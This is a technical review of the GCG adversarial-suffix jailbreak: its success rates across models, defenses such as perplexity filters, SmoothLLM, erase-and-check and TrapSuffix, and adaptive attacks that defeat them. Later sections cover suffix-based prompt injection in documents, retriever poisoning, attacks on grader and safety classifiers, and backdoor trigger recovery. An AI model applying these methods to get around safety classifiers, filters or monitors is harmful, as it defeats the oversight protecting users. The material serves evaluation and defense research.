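The Qwen2.5 models come from one family, and GCG needed 20 times as much compute on the largest as on the smallest. The largest has about 15 times as many parameters, so each forward pass takes about 15 times as much compute. Most of the increase would therefore occur even if the attack succeeded after the same number of steps on every model. An attacker would still need the extra compute. Templates reached a 50% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model with about a seventeenth of the compute GCG needed.

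GCG's final rate also fell from 99% to 73%. Larger forward passes can't explain this drop, so it is some evidence that the larger models were harder to attack within ten steps. But ten steps with 128 candidates use only 1,280 loss evaluations, 0.5% of the original number, so the gap might close in a longer search.

Many of the early successes on these curves probably came from requests that the model was already close to answering, or from a lenient judge, rather than from the search. By the paper's formula, one GCG step on the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 200 × 10¹² FLOPs, so half the requests had succeeded after an average of roughly two steps, when most of the 20 starting exclamation marks were still in place. In one of the paper's examples, from an attack in which another model rewrites the prompt, the judge marked a harmless answer unsafe after the request had drifted from piracy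 to sharing open-source software.

The Tulu 3 results show the effect of training more clearly, because the models are the same size. Before any safety training, GCG succeeded on every request. Supervised training lowered its success rate to 31%, and the two later stages raised it to 52% and 54%. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, was also more vulnerable to GCG than the ordinary model, although it resisted rewritten prompts better. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to its training on attacks in natural language, which look nothing like GCG's suffixes. They found similar rankings of models on JailbreakBench.

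### Newer models

In tests by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, GCG suffixes for single requests worked barely more often than plain requests on two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B. The researchers suggest three possible reasons: safety training may have improved, their search stopped early when it made no progress, and GCG's results vary widely. By their count, published rates for Llama-2-7B alone range from 23.7% to 88%. The 88% is for a shared suffix tested on the requests it was trained on, so this range mixes different experiments.

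Other tests of the same or newer models suggest that the low success rates came from the search. GCG did much better on Llama-3.1-8B in the 250-step runs by Beyer and colleagues, although they used a different judge and different requests. Faster-GCG succeeded on most requests to the newer Qwen3.5-4B. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was no more resistant than Llama 2 under any of the three judges.

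A poor target could also explain some low rates, since new target wording greatly improved Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's shared suffix on Llama-3.1-8B. Given these results, a model's release date alone is unlikely to predict its resistance to GCG, though particular new models may resist it better. Testing this would require a long, tuned search with a suitable target on several generations of one model family, with the same judge scoring all the outputs.

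### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it answers, so an affirmative opening is no longer tied to a compliant answer. Ideally, the attacker would make the answer itself begin with the target, but the answer depends on the reasoning, which may change with each candidate suffix. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) calls this approach infeasible because the reasoning can exceed 1,000 tokens. At that length, the model would have to write over half a million tokens per step before the attacker could compare 512 candidates.

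The GCG attack in that paper instead places the target directly after the marker that opens the reasoning. The loss then takes little compute, but the model can start its reasoning with "Sure, here is a soup recipe", go on to generate a reminder that it must not give out soup recipes, and refuse. The attack would then fail even though the loss was close to zero. An affirmative reply is also an unusual way to start reasoning, which makes the search harder. A low success rate with this target is therefore weak evidence that reasoning protects the model.

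The 4.0% that Tan and colleagues report for GPT-OSS-20B has the same problem, and their search was also short. DJA, the attack that takes its targets from the model's own replies, eventually succeeded on every request it tried on GPT-OSS-20B. DJA also uses a different optimizer and a fairly lenient judge, so the choice of target may not explain the whole difference. Still, GPT-OSS-20B was clearly less robust than the 4% suggests, even though DJA needed far more rounds on it than on most other models.

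### Closed models

Outsiders can't compute a closed model's gradients, so they can only test whether suffixes made on other models transfer to it. In September 2026, *Breadth Beats Depth* reported that GCG suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 44.8% of HarmBench requests to Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025, and 43.3% of those to the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same suffixes succeeded on 79.0% of requests to Mistral-7B but only 5.8% of those to Gemma-7B.

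The suffixes may not account for all the successes, because the test prompt also told the model to begin its response with the target. Three versions of GCG had success rates between 41.7% and 44.8% on Gemini, but between 43.3% and 71.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The similar rates on Gemini would make sense if the instruction caused most of the successes there.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested transfer to Qwen3-8B, an open model they used as a stand-in for a closed one. Suffixes optimized on Qwen2.5-0.5B succeeded on 15% of requests. The success rate rose quickly in the first few steps and then leveled off, so more steps on the small model would probably have added little.

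Neither these results nor the 2023 results on GPT-4 and Claude 2 provide a rate for the leading closed models of late 2026. The defenses around closed models have also changed. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis note that large providers now monitor replies with separate classifiers that can end a session. When a transferred suffix fails on such a service, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused or a classifier intervened. The failure also doesn't show how well GCG would work with the model's own gradients, which only the developer can test.

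## Defenses and how to test them

Most GCG suffixes look like gibberish, and many stop working when a few characters change. Some defenses use these weaknesses to catch or break a suffix before the model answers. Others train the model so that a search is less likely to find a working suffix. Most defenses do well against standard GCG, but results are much less certain against an attacker who knows which defense is in place. Many also make the model slower or less useful for ordinary users.

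### Filtering and rewriting the prompt

In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested two filters based on perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average negative log-probability per token. If a model gives every token of a text a probability of 1/50, the text's perplexity is 50. One filter blocks a prompt if its overall perplexity is high, and the other blocks it if any window of ten tokens has high perplexity. The second filter can catch a suffix that a long, fluent request would hide from the first. Suppose the negative log-probability averages 3 over a 60-token request and 10 over a 20-token suffix. The average for the whole prompt is only 4.75, but it is about 10 in windows that lie within the suffix.

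Jain and colleagues set each perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix. On five open models, the filters caught nearly every GCG suffix, but one also blocked 6% of ordinary instructions and the other 9%. Jain and colleagues consider this too many to reject outright and suggest passing suspicious prompts to another defense.

One such defense is to have a second model paraphrase the prompt, which usually keeps the request and loses the suffix. With GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser, the attack success rates were:

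| Model | No suffix | GCG suffix | GCG suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little for Alpaca, which complied with most requests anyway. It also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by roughly 10% to 15%, partly because the paraphraser sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewriting it.

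Retokenization leaves the text unchanged but splits some tokens into smaller ones, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing". Randomly skipping 40% of the tokenizer's merges lowered GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. It also raised Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests without a suffix from 6% to 11%, perhaps because safety training had used only normal tokenization.

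Jain and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defense. In one example, an attacker with the paraphraser's weights could make it return an adversarial string unchanged. The perplexity filter was harder to evade. When the search also had to keep perplexity low, its success rate soon fell to about that of requests without a suffix. They did not settle whether this was due to the filter's strength or the limits of the optimizers available in 2023.

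### Readable attacks and a common limit

Later work favors the second explanation. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested attacks under a perplexity limit based on counts of neighboring tokens:

p(next token | previous token) = count of the pair / count of the previous token

If "chicken" occurs 1,000 times in the data and "chicken soup" 50 times, the probability of "soup" after "chicken" is 0.05. The pair counts come from a trillion tokens of text, with one added to each count so that an unseen pair doesn't have a probability of zero. The limit applies to every window of eight tokens and is set to accept 99.9% of natural text. It doesn't depend on the target model, so it can be used to compare attacks on different models.

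Ordinary GCG suffixes almost never met the limit. But after Boreiko and colleagues adapted the attacks to it, GCG and a related random search kept most of their success and still did better on average than several attacks designed to produce readable text. A stricter limit reduced success much further on Llama-2-7B, but would also reject more ordinary prompts.

Even the lenient limit rejected 29% of HarmBench requests in German and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% of the same requests in English. The text used for the counts was officially English only.

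*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, from 2026, searches for suffixes that read like ordinary writing, guided by a language model that generates fluent text. Perplexity filters and guard models (separate models that screen prompts) detected its prompts less often than those of other attacks. A filter for strange-looking text therefore defends against only one kind of suffix.

### Random edits and a vote

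Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce GCG's success from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%. Their defense uses this fragility as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a set share of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy, and have a judge decide which responses are jailbreaks.
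3. Return a response that agrees with the majority.

The edits can fall anywhere in the prompt, since the defense has no information about whether there is a suffix or where it starts. With only two copies and 10% of characters replaced, GCG's success rate fell to 14% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2. Using more than six copies could bring it below 1% on both.

The defense comes with a formula for its chance of success. Let α be the probability that a randomly edited copy fails to jailbreak the model. The vote blocks the attack if at least half the copies fail:

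p(attack blocked) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With α = 0.8 and ten copies, the probability is 99.4%, compared with 80% for a single copy. With α = 0.4, ten copies block the attack only 37% of the time, which is slightly worse than one copy. Voting therefore helps only if most edited copies fail.

Robey and colleagues calculate α by assuming that a suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it fails exactly when k or more of its characters change. Their typical Llama 2 prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Editing 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, on average about nine of them in the suffix, so a suffix with k = 2 would almost certainly fail.

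The assumption is strictly false whenever another working suffix of the same length differs from the original in k or more characters. Random edits would almost never produce that other suffix, so the formula can still be a good approximation. An attacker may also find a suffix that still works after edits, which is a more serious problem. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM in place of the strict one.

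Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM. Because GCG can't compute gradients through the defense's random character edits, they optimized suffixes against a differentiable substitute, then tried them on SmoothLLM. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is only modest evidence of robustness, because the substitute may have been a poor model of the defense.

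SmoothLLM runs the model N times instead of once, and its edits also damage ordinary prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% on Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% on Vicuna. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes this kind of trade-off as unfavorable and instead uses changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

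Robey and colleagues also propose answering the original, unedited prompt unless the vote indicates a jailbreak. They report that this variant preserves ordinary performance and is similarly robust. But under the rule as they describe it, a fragile suffix would fail on the edited copies, so the vote would indicate no jailbreak and the defense would return the jailbroken answer to the original prompt. The published description doesn't explain how this variant could be robust.

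### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how fragile the suffix is. Its method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then again with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on, up to d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

Suppose an attacker adds 20 tokens to a request and d is at least 20. One of the shortened versions is then exactly the original request. If the filter flags that request by itself, erase-and-check must block the attack, whatever the 20 tokens are. Averaged over a set of harmful requests, this gives

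detection rate with any suffix of up to d tokens ≥ filter's detection rate without a suffix

The guaranteed rate on AdvBench was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test requests with DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task. However, Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on other AdvBench requests, and the benchmark's many near-copies probably made this test easier than real use.

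The guarantee doesn't cover longer suffixes, requests that the filter misses, or attacks that reword the request. Erasing tokens can also make a harmless prompt look forbidden. If the filter blocks soup recipes, erase-and-check could reject "Explain how to make soup stains disappear" because erasing the last two words leaves "Explain how to make soup". In the suffix tests, erase-and-check still accepted at least 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

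Covering adversarial tokens that aren't at the end of the prompt takes many more checks. For a 20-token prompt with up to six adversarial tokens, there are six shortened versions to check if the tokens are at the end, 105 if they form one block anywhere, and about 60,000 if they can be scattered. Checking scattered erasures of up to six tokens with DistilBERT took 28 seconds per prompt. A faster version for suffixes checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It detected over 90% of GCG attacks on the filter in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt, but it has no guarantee.

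### Training against the search

Adversarial training puts attacks into a model's training data along with the desired refusals. This is slow with GCG because a single suffix can take hours to find. Jain and colleagues tried using harmful prompts written by people instead, but GCG still succeeded on 95% to 96% of requests, so this training evidently gave little protection against optimized suffixes.

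The R2D2 method in *HarmBench* trains a model on GCG suffixes. It saves compute by keeping a pool of suffixes and continuing to optimize them as the model changes, instead of restarting each search. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to Zephyr 7B with R2D2, compared with about 32% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The training improved Zephyr's resistance to every attack tested, but it helped less against those that differed most from GCG, such as attacks in which another model rewrites the request. *HarmBench* therefore suggests training on several kinds of attack.

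Circuit breakers act on the harmful reply itself, not on the refusal direction. Training pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from their original values and keeps its activations on ordinary text nearly unchanged. If an attacker gets past the refusal, the model should be unable to write a coherent harmful answer, so an affirmative opening helps the attacker much less.

### TrapSuffix

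The defense that Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, propose is aimed at the search. They choose 100 rare traps, which are tokens or short strings, and fine-tune a small set of added weights with four extra loss terms:

- The target-string loss should be lower for a suffix with a trap than for a similar suffix without one.
- The loss for suffixes with traps should nevertheless be high enough to prevent compliance.
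- The token gradient should give a trap the best score, so that searches like GCG put it on their shortlists.
- With a trap in the suffix, the model should prefer a harmless reply that is not a refusal, so that an attack looking only for refusals stops too early.

For example, adding a trap might lower the loss from 6.0 to 5.5. The search would keep the trap because the loss fell, even though 5.5 is still too high for the attack to work. If a suffix succeeds, any trap in it can help the developer recognize the attack.

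Du and colleagues compared several defenses on 100 requests per model. The table shows GCG's success rate and each defense's average delay across all the attacks they tested. WildGuard is a guard model, which they used to screen prompts.

| Defense | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 7% | 71% | none |
| Perplexity filter | 4% | 3% | 9% | 0.09 s |
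| SmoothLLM | 10% | 1% | 2% | 38.8 s |
| WildGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3 s |
| TrapSuffix | 0% | 0% | 5% | almost none |

TrapSuffix's main advantage over WildGuard is that it adds about 16 megabytes of memory, compared with 29 gigabytes for WildGuard. The perplexity filter and SmoothLLM did much worse against some of the other attacks. Robey and colleagues had reported that SmoothLLM reduced a random-search attack to near zero, but in this comparison the same attack still worked on most requests to two of the three models.

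The attack success rates reported for TrapSuffix exclude jailbreaks that contained a trap, because Du and colleagues count a traced attack as a successful defense. Over five attacks and three models, 124 of about 1,500 attempts (8.3%) produced a harmful reply. Du and colleagues could trace 109 of these, leaving 15, or about 1% of all attempts. The abstract gives the average as below 0.01%, apparently because the table's fraction of 0.01 was read as a percentage.

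Tracing a jailbreak prevents harm only if the developer acts on it in time. Blocking every prompt that contains a trap could also affect ordinary users. Du and colleagues use a threshold of zero and suggest setting it at about the 80th percentile of scores for ordinary prompts, which ensures only that about 80% of those prompts contain no traps. Fine-tuning also changed the models' other abilities somewhat. For instance, Qwen's score on a science test fell from 82.6% to 78.4%, while Llama's rose from 70.0% to 76.2%.

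In adaptive tests on Qwen, GCG succeeded on none of 25 requests, even when it was given all the traps and set to avoid them. Its success rate was still 0% after 4,000 steps. These results are limited evidence for the defense, because GCG succeeded on only 4 of 25 requests without it, and zero successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The rate also stayed at 0% when any one or two of the four extra loss terms were removed, and there was no comparison with a model fine-tuned without any of them. The tests therefore can't show that the traps stopped GCG.

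### What a failed attack shows

A low GCG success rate, which developers often treat as evidence that a model is robust, supports that conclusion only if the search was strong enough to find a working suffix, used a loss suited to the defense, and had a realistic budget.

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly the search can fail. It tests StruQ and SecAlign, two prompt injection defenses that train a model to ignore injected instructions. The audit method, Checkpoint-GCG, uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers can save during this training. It first finds a suffix for an early checkpoint, when the model is still easy to attack, then uses that suffix to start the search on the next checkpoint, and repeats this until it reaches the finished model. Neighboring checkpoints have similar weights,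 so a suffix that works on one usually needs only small changes to work on the next.

The attacks tried to make the model follow an injected instruction to print one harmless word. With 500 steps, ordinary GCG succeeded on 6% of 50 samples against Llama-3-8B with SecAlign. Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on up to 96% of samples against SecAlign and up to 100% against StruQ, depending on the model. Giving ordinary GCG as many total steps per sample as Checkpoint-GCG raised its success rate only slightly.

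Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 20 samples with different injected instructions. With the same number of steps, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 80% and ordinary GCG on 15%. Ordinary GCG therefore failed on at least 13 of the 16 samples where Checkpoint-GCG found a working suffix. Those suffixes worked on the finished model, so ordinary GCG failed because its search missed suffixes that existed. ARCA failed similarly on problems that Carlini and colleagues built with known solutions.

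Another kind of search can expose the same weakness without checkpoints. Boreiko and colleagues found that, with no perplexity limit, GCG succeeded on 1% of requests to Llama-3.2-1B, a 2024 model, while random search combined with a hand-written template succeeded on 95%. The template may account for much of the difference, but the model was clearly not robust.

Even a strong search can fail if it minimizes the wrong quantity. In the REINFORCE experiments, changing GCG's loss and target made it far more successful against circuit breakers. GCG may fail against TrapSuffix for a similar reason. Its loss fell further, relative to its starting value, on the defended models than on the undefended ones, but the attack still failed. Du and colleagues interpret these curves as evidence that the defense makes the search harder. They also suggest that target-string loss is a poor guide to success on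 these models, so an attack with another loss might do better. Boreiko and colleagues saw the same mismatch between loss and success on Gemma-7B, which had no special defense beyond a safety-oriented system prompt.

Jain and colleagues argue that a defense has value if it greatly increases the compute an attack needs, since real attackers have limited compute. Boreiko and colleagues warn that this increase can be mistaken for robustness. They adapted the same attack to their own limit and to one based on the target model's perplexity. The attack succeeded equally often under both, but it needed several times as much compute under the perplexity limit, so testing with a smaller compute budget would have made that limit look stronger than it was.

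The usual 500 steps also take little compute for a determined attacker. At the rate Beyer and colleagues estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, 500 steps require about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. A processor sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about seven minutes, although real searches are often slower.

### Adaptive attacks and access to gradients

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defense and designs an attack for it. The practice comes from research on image classifiers, where defenses that stopped existing attacks often failed against attacks designed for them. It follows an older rule in cryptography, cited by Yang and colleagues, that one should assume the enemy knows the system. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports stronger adaptive attacks that bypass defenses against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

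Jain and colleagues object that a full white-box test is often too strict, because the operator of a closed chatbot can keep the weights of both the model and its filters secret. Some commercial systems, such as Apple's Face ID, already rely partly on secret model parameters. The researchers also point out that anyone with a chat model's weights can remove its safety training by fine-tuning, which makes a suffix unnecessary.

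The second argument doesn't apply to prompt injection, because someone who hides an instruction in a web page can't fine-tune the model that will process it. But if that model is open-weight, the attacker can download a copy, optimize a suffix on it, and put the suffix in the page. The same applies to a company's chatbot that runs on an open-weight model.

Secrecy also gives limited protection when related models are public. Yang and colleagues optimized one suffix for many prompts on Llama-3-8B with SecAlign, using intermediate checkpoints from its training. Without further optimization, the suffix succeeded on 63.9% of samples against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model with a newer version of the defense, compared with 0% for a suffix from ordinary GCG. If the checkpoints are unavailable, attackers who have both the undefended and the defended weights can approximate them. Attacks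 using these approximations had a 90% success rate on 20 samples.

Some evidence does support Jain and colleagues. Suffixes made on defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B, so an attacker without a closely related model would have had a much harder time. A developer can still run the stronger test before release, because the checkpoints already exist and the audit takes about as much compute as a standard evaluation. Yang and colleagues suggest adding the suffixes the audit finds to the training data.

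## Uses on targets other than refusals

GCG's search step needs only tokens it can change and a loss that is differentiable with respect to them, so it also works with targets unrelated to refusals. Researchers have replaced the affirmative opening with memorized passages, the outputs of hidden backdoors, similarity scores, and patterns of internal activations, much as AutoPrompt used a similar search to test factual knowledge. The search can often reach a low loss on these targets too, but researchers can't always use the resulting string to answer their question.

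### Memorized text

Language models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, which matters for privacy and copyright. A common test gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether it continues exactly. A developer can defeat this test by instructing the model not to quote, which leaves the passage in the weights. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, propose a different measure, the adversarial compression ratio:

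ratio = tokens in the passage / tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce it

If 5 tokens are enough to elicit a 20-token quotation, the ratio of quotation length to prompt length is 4. Five tokens can hardly contain the quotation, so most of it must come from the weights. A training passage counts as memorized if its ratio exceeds the chosen threshold of 1.

Here the target string is the passage, and the search can change the entire prompt. GCG works with a fixed number of tokens, so a procedure called MiniPrompt runs it repeatedly with prompts of different lengths. The first run starts from five random tokens and takes up to 200 steps. After a success, MiniPrompt tries one token fewer. After a failure, it adds five tokens and allows 20% more steps. GCG may miss a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio of passage length to prompt length is a lower bound on the true ratio.

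On Pythia-1.4B, a 2023 model with public training data, almost half of a set of famous quotations had a ratio above 1. So did some Wikipedia sentences, mostly ones that appear many times on the internet. The search never found a prompt shorter than the target for random strings of tokens or for news sentences published after the model's training. The news sentences are the better control, because counting nearly guarantees the result for random strings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, strings of a given length outnumber all shorter prompts by about 32,000 to one. Each prompt produces only one output under greedy decoding, so shorter prompts can produce at most about one in 32,000 of those strings.

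Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested unlearning, training meant to remove particular facts. They taught a small model about invented authors and then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps of this training, the model could no longer exactly complete any of the answers it was meant to forget, but short prompts still elicited a considerable share of them.

A ratio above 1 is weak evidence by itself, as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows with two quotations from athletes. On Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, a 14-token prompt produced a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, a ratio of 1.21. A 22-token prompt produced a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, a ratio of 1.05. The model can't have memorized a remark made years after its training. The prompt itself supplied many of the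 remark's words.

This counterexample meets a looser standard than the original definition. The released MiniPrompt code stops as soon as every target token is the most probable one in a single pass over the text, but small numerical differences can change a token when the model generates the passage. In 11 of 16 runs by Cooper and colleagues, a prompt that the code marked as successful failed to reproduce its target. They therefore required a geometric-mean probability of at least 0.9 per token. At exactly 0.9, sampling would produce the whole 23-token remark only about 9% of the time, and greedy decoding might not produce it at all.

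A higher threshold would exclude Brunson's remark, but the right threshold probably depends on the model and the kind of text. Cooper and colleagues propose setting it by running the same test on comparable passages from outside the training data. If a passage scores higher than all of 99 such controls, the chance of this happening without memorization is at most 1 in 100, provided the controls really are comparable.

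### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a behavior that someone has trained a model to show only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An auditor who knows the behavior but not the trigger can use GCG to search for an input that produces the behavior.

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 tested this approach. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in a Pythia model, ten for each of 100 target strings. They gave entrants all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and asked for the triggers for the other 80. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports two scores, both from 0 to 1. The first measures how closely the model's output matches the target when it receives a submitted trigger, and the second, recall, measures how closely the submitted triggers match the planted ones.

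The winning GCG entry scored 0.987 for producing the targets but only 0.167 for recall of the planted triggers. Random sentences resembling the known triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17 through accidental overlap, so the winners had recovered almost nothing about the planted triggers.

The gap arises because any string that produces the target has a low loss, whether or not it is the planted trigger. The AdvBench tests showed that GCG can often make a model without a backdoor output an exact string, so finding a string that works isn't evidence that a backdoor exists. The planted triggers were also not consistently local minima of the loss. A search that started from one could often find a nearby string with a lower loss, so a stronger optimizer might only move further from the trigger. Entrants tried several other objectives, but none singled out the planted triggers.

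*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models. Three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger and instead found ordinary jailbreak suffixes. This is unsurprising for plain GCG, because it searched for a five-token suffix that made the model begin its response affirmatively, and any jailbreak would do that.

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simple look-up. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the behavior appeared. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. But it was in the pool from the start, so the test doesn't show that an auditor could find an unknown trigger. An auditor could test every single token with millions of model runs, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has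 about a billion two-token combinations.

Activating a backdoor may not require the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a five-token trigger in several models and found that parts of it often worked. On the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can activate a backdoor. An approximate trigger could be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a model is safe to use, but the auditor still has to distinguish it from a suffix that would work on any model.

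Bullwinkel and colleagues use memorization instead of gradient search to find backdoor triggers. They give the model only the template tokens that come before a user's message and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces examples from its poisoned training data, including the trigger. Their scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and checks whether each one changes the model's attention and output in ways typical of a trigger. It requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

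The scanner depends on the model having memorized the trigger. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), it ranked the true trigger first on one public backdoored model but extracted nothing from two others, even though their triggers always worked. The training loss for those two covered only the replies, not the prompts, which is probably why the models didn't reproduce the triggers. The scanner also flagged none of 18 models whose poisoned behavior had no explicit trigger.

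GCG-style methods also struggle when the auditor doesn't know the planted output, because they have to search for the trigger and the output together. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes the loss as oscillating too severely for such a search to settle on either. One alternative, BAIT, looks for the output first by trying different first tokens and checking whether the model continues with the same text regardless of the prompt.

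Triggers defined by meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028, are also hard to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues learned steering vectors (changes to a model's activations) that produced the planted behavior, then interpreted them to infer the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. GCG finds strings that activate a backdoor but don't resemble its trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) had the opposite problem with a trigger built around the word "deployment". It found related phrases, but none of them activated the backdoor.

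### Documents, search results and graders

In a prompt injection, the attacker places the optimized tokens after an instruction hidden in a document and uses the start of the desired reply as the target. The suffix has to make the model follow the hidden instruction instead of the user's, rather than overcome a refusal. In the audits by Yang and colleagues, the suffixes gradually shifted the model's attention from the user's instruction to the injected one, which resembles the hijacking seen in jailbreaks.

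The attacker usually controls only the document and can't know what the user will ask, so a universal suffix is more useful than one fitted to a single prompt. Even a low success rate can matter if many people's assistants process the document. If a suffix had a 10% chance of working in each conversation, independently of the others, it would have an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 conversations.

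Poisoning a search system requires a different loss, because a dense retriever writes no text and only compares embeddings. The attacker changes tokens in a passage to minimize

loss = −average over queries of (query embedding · passage embedding)

If a query's embedding is (1, 2), a passage at (0.5, 1) has a similarity of 2.5, and changing the passage's embedding to (1, 1.5) raises this to 4. Whether 4 is enough depends on the other passages' scores, because the passage must rank above them. The passages that Su and colleagues optimized reached the top 20 for most new queries on some retrievers, but for very few on the retrievers that were hardest to attack. If another model then writes an answer from the results, a retrieved passage must also influence that answer, which is a separate objective.

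Someone attacking a model that grades answers can put optimized tokens in a submitted answer and use a favorable verdict as the target. The verdict may be only a word or a number, so the attack doesn't depend on what the model writes afterward. The attacker doesn't know the competing answers, so they need to average the loss over many possible ones. A safety classifier, like the one attacked in *Claudini*, is also a grader, with "safe" and "unsafe" as its verdicts.

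### Safety instructions

Developers can use the same search to strengthen a model's instructions. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, left a one-sentence safety instruction unchanged and used GCG to find a suffix for it. Their loss has no target string. It compares the model's activations at the last token of the query with the instruction (A′) and without it (A):

λ = (A′ · A) / (length of A)²

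If A is (2, 1) and A′ is (3, 1), λ is 7/5, or 1.4. When the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, as they did in practice, a λ close to 1 means that the instruction has little effect. The search tries to raise λ on harmful queries and keep it near 1 on harmless ones:

loss = −(average of λ² on harmful queries) + ρ × (average of (1 − λ²)² on harmless queries)

At λ = 1.4, a harmful query contributes −1.96 and a harmless one contributes 0.92ρ. A larger ρ therefore puts more weight on avoiding unnecessary refusals.

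On Gemma 3 1B, the original instruction reduced compliance with harmful requests from 26.5% to 13.8%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 11.6% to 19.6%. Optimization with a small ρ could bring harmful compliance below 2%, but the model then refused more than half the harmless requests. The best GCG suffix lowered both rates, harmful compliance by 2.8 percentage points and refusals of harmless requests by 3.6.

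These gains amount to three or four requests out of 100 of each kind. The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, but they reflect variation between five sets of replies to the same requests, so another set of requests could give a different result. Dherin and colleagues also tested 11 suffixes and picked this one as the strongest, which probably inflates its gains somewhat. The harmful requests came from an expanded version of JailbreakBench, not from an attack adapted to the new instruction, so we can't tell from this test whether the suffix makes GCG attacks harder.

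### Steering vectors from suffixes

Using a steering vector requires access to the model's internals while it writes. The suffixes that Akar optimized to match activations avoid this requirement. They minimize

loss = Σ (activation with the suffix − activation with the steering vector)²

The sum covers four layers and the template tokens just before the reply. The activation loss worked better than a target string at making models answer in German. With a German opening sentence as the target, ordinary GCG made Gemma-2-2B answer 37% of 30 prompts in German, compared with 87% for the activation loss. The gap was smaller on Qwen3-1.7B, 83% against 97%. Akar tried only one German sentence, so another target might have done better.

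One suffix, optimized on 20 prompts to make a model answer in German, worked on 73% of 30 new prompts. With the larger Gemma-2-9B, it worked only 5% of the time on the original 20. Akar then repeated the search and had GPT-5.5 rewrite the suffix as fluent text halfway through. The resulting suffix worked on 97% of the new prompts, and on all 30 with Gemma-2-9B. The rewriting may have turned the suffix into something close to an ordinary request for German, which other models would also follow.

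Akar also derived steering vectors from the suffixes. Vectors from individual suffixes made the model answer 63% of prompts in German, compared with 80% for the averaged vectors described earlier. Averaging probably cancels effects peculiar to one suffix. The experiment was somewhat circular, because Akar had optimized the suffixes to reproduce a known steering vector. A harder test would use suffixes optimized only for the model's output.

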